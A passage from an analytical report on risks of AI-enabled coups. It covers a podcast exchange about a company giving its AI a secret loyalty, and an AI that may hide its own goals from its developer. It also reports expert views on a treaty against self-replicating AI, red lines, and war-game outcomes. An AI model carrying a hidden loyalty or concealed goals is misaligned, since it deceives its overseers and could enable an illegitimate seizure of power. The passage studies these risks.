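He then said the estimate should perhaps be higher, because either a company or a head of state could stage a coup. If each route independently had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one coup would be 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. A head of state might find it easier, since he or she could openly order military AI systems to obey the president and claim a legal right to do so.

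The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that fear might stop a company from giving its AI a secret loyalty, because an AI that can hide a loyalty from everyone else might also be hiding its own goals from the company. Davidson replied that the company could run tests that it hadn't taught the AI to pass. But he accepted that a plotter would probably have to get its AI into the military faster than rivals did, and that a company worried about losing control of its AI would hesitate to do this.

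Davidson's estimate indicates how seriously one specialist takes an extreme outcome. It isn't a forecast of private use in general, because a company could get rich from a secret model without overthrowing anyone, and a president could stage a coup with AI systems that others also had.

### What they thought of a ban

Field and colleagues also included an optional question asking whether an international treaty to stop AI systems from copying or improving themselves autonomously would be a good idea, and what could go wrong. They did not ask how likely governments were to agree to one.

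Participants disagreed about whether to set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if crossed. One said it would be "a nightmare" to verify that companies were obeying them. Another said a limit could block useful work if set too early and would be useless if set too late. Five clearly preferred rules that would make companies tell outsiders what they were doing, and often raised the idea without being asked.

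Treaties also do poorly in both the scenario and the games. In *AI 2027*, China is behind in August 2027 and wants an arms control agreement, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When the facilitator privately asked each party whether it would cheat, usually at least one said yes.

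None of these projects asked anyone to compare the chance of private use with the chance of prevention. The interview question about release assumed that somebody had developed the system, so the ten who expected secrecy were saying what would happen if prevention failed. Their answers don't show how likely they thought prevention was.

A forecaster could combine the two questions. Suppose that if anyone builds the system, there is a 50 per cent chance that a company uses it privately for a substantial period. If the chance of prevention is 20 per cent, the overall chance of private use is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, twice the chance of prevention. The two are equally likely when the chance of prevention is one in three. The 50 per cent is only an illustration, because an outcome doesn't have an even chance of happening just because half of a small group expects it.
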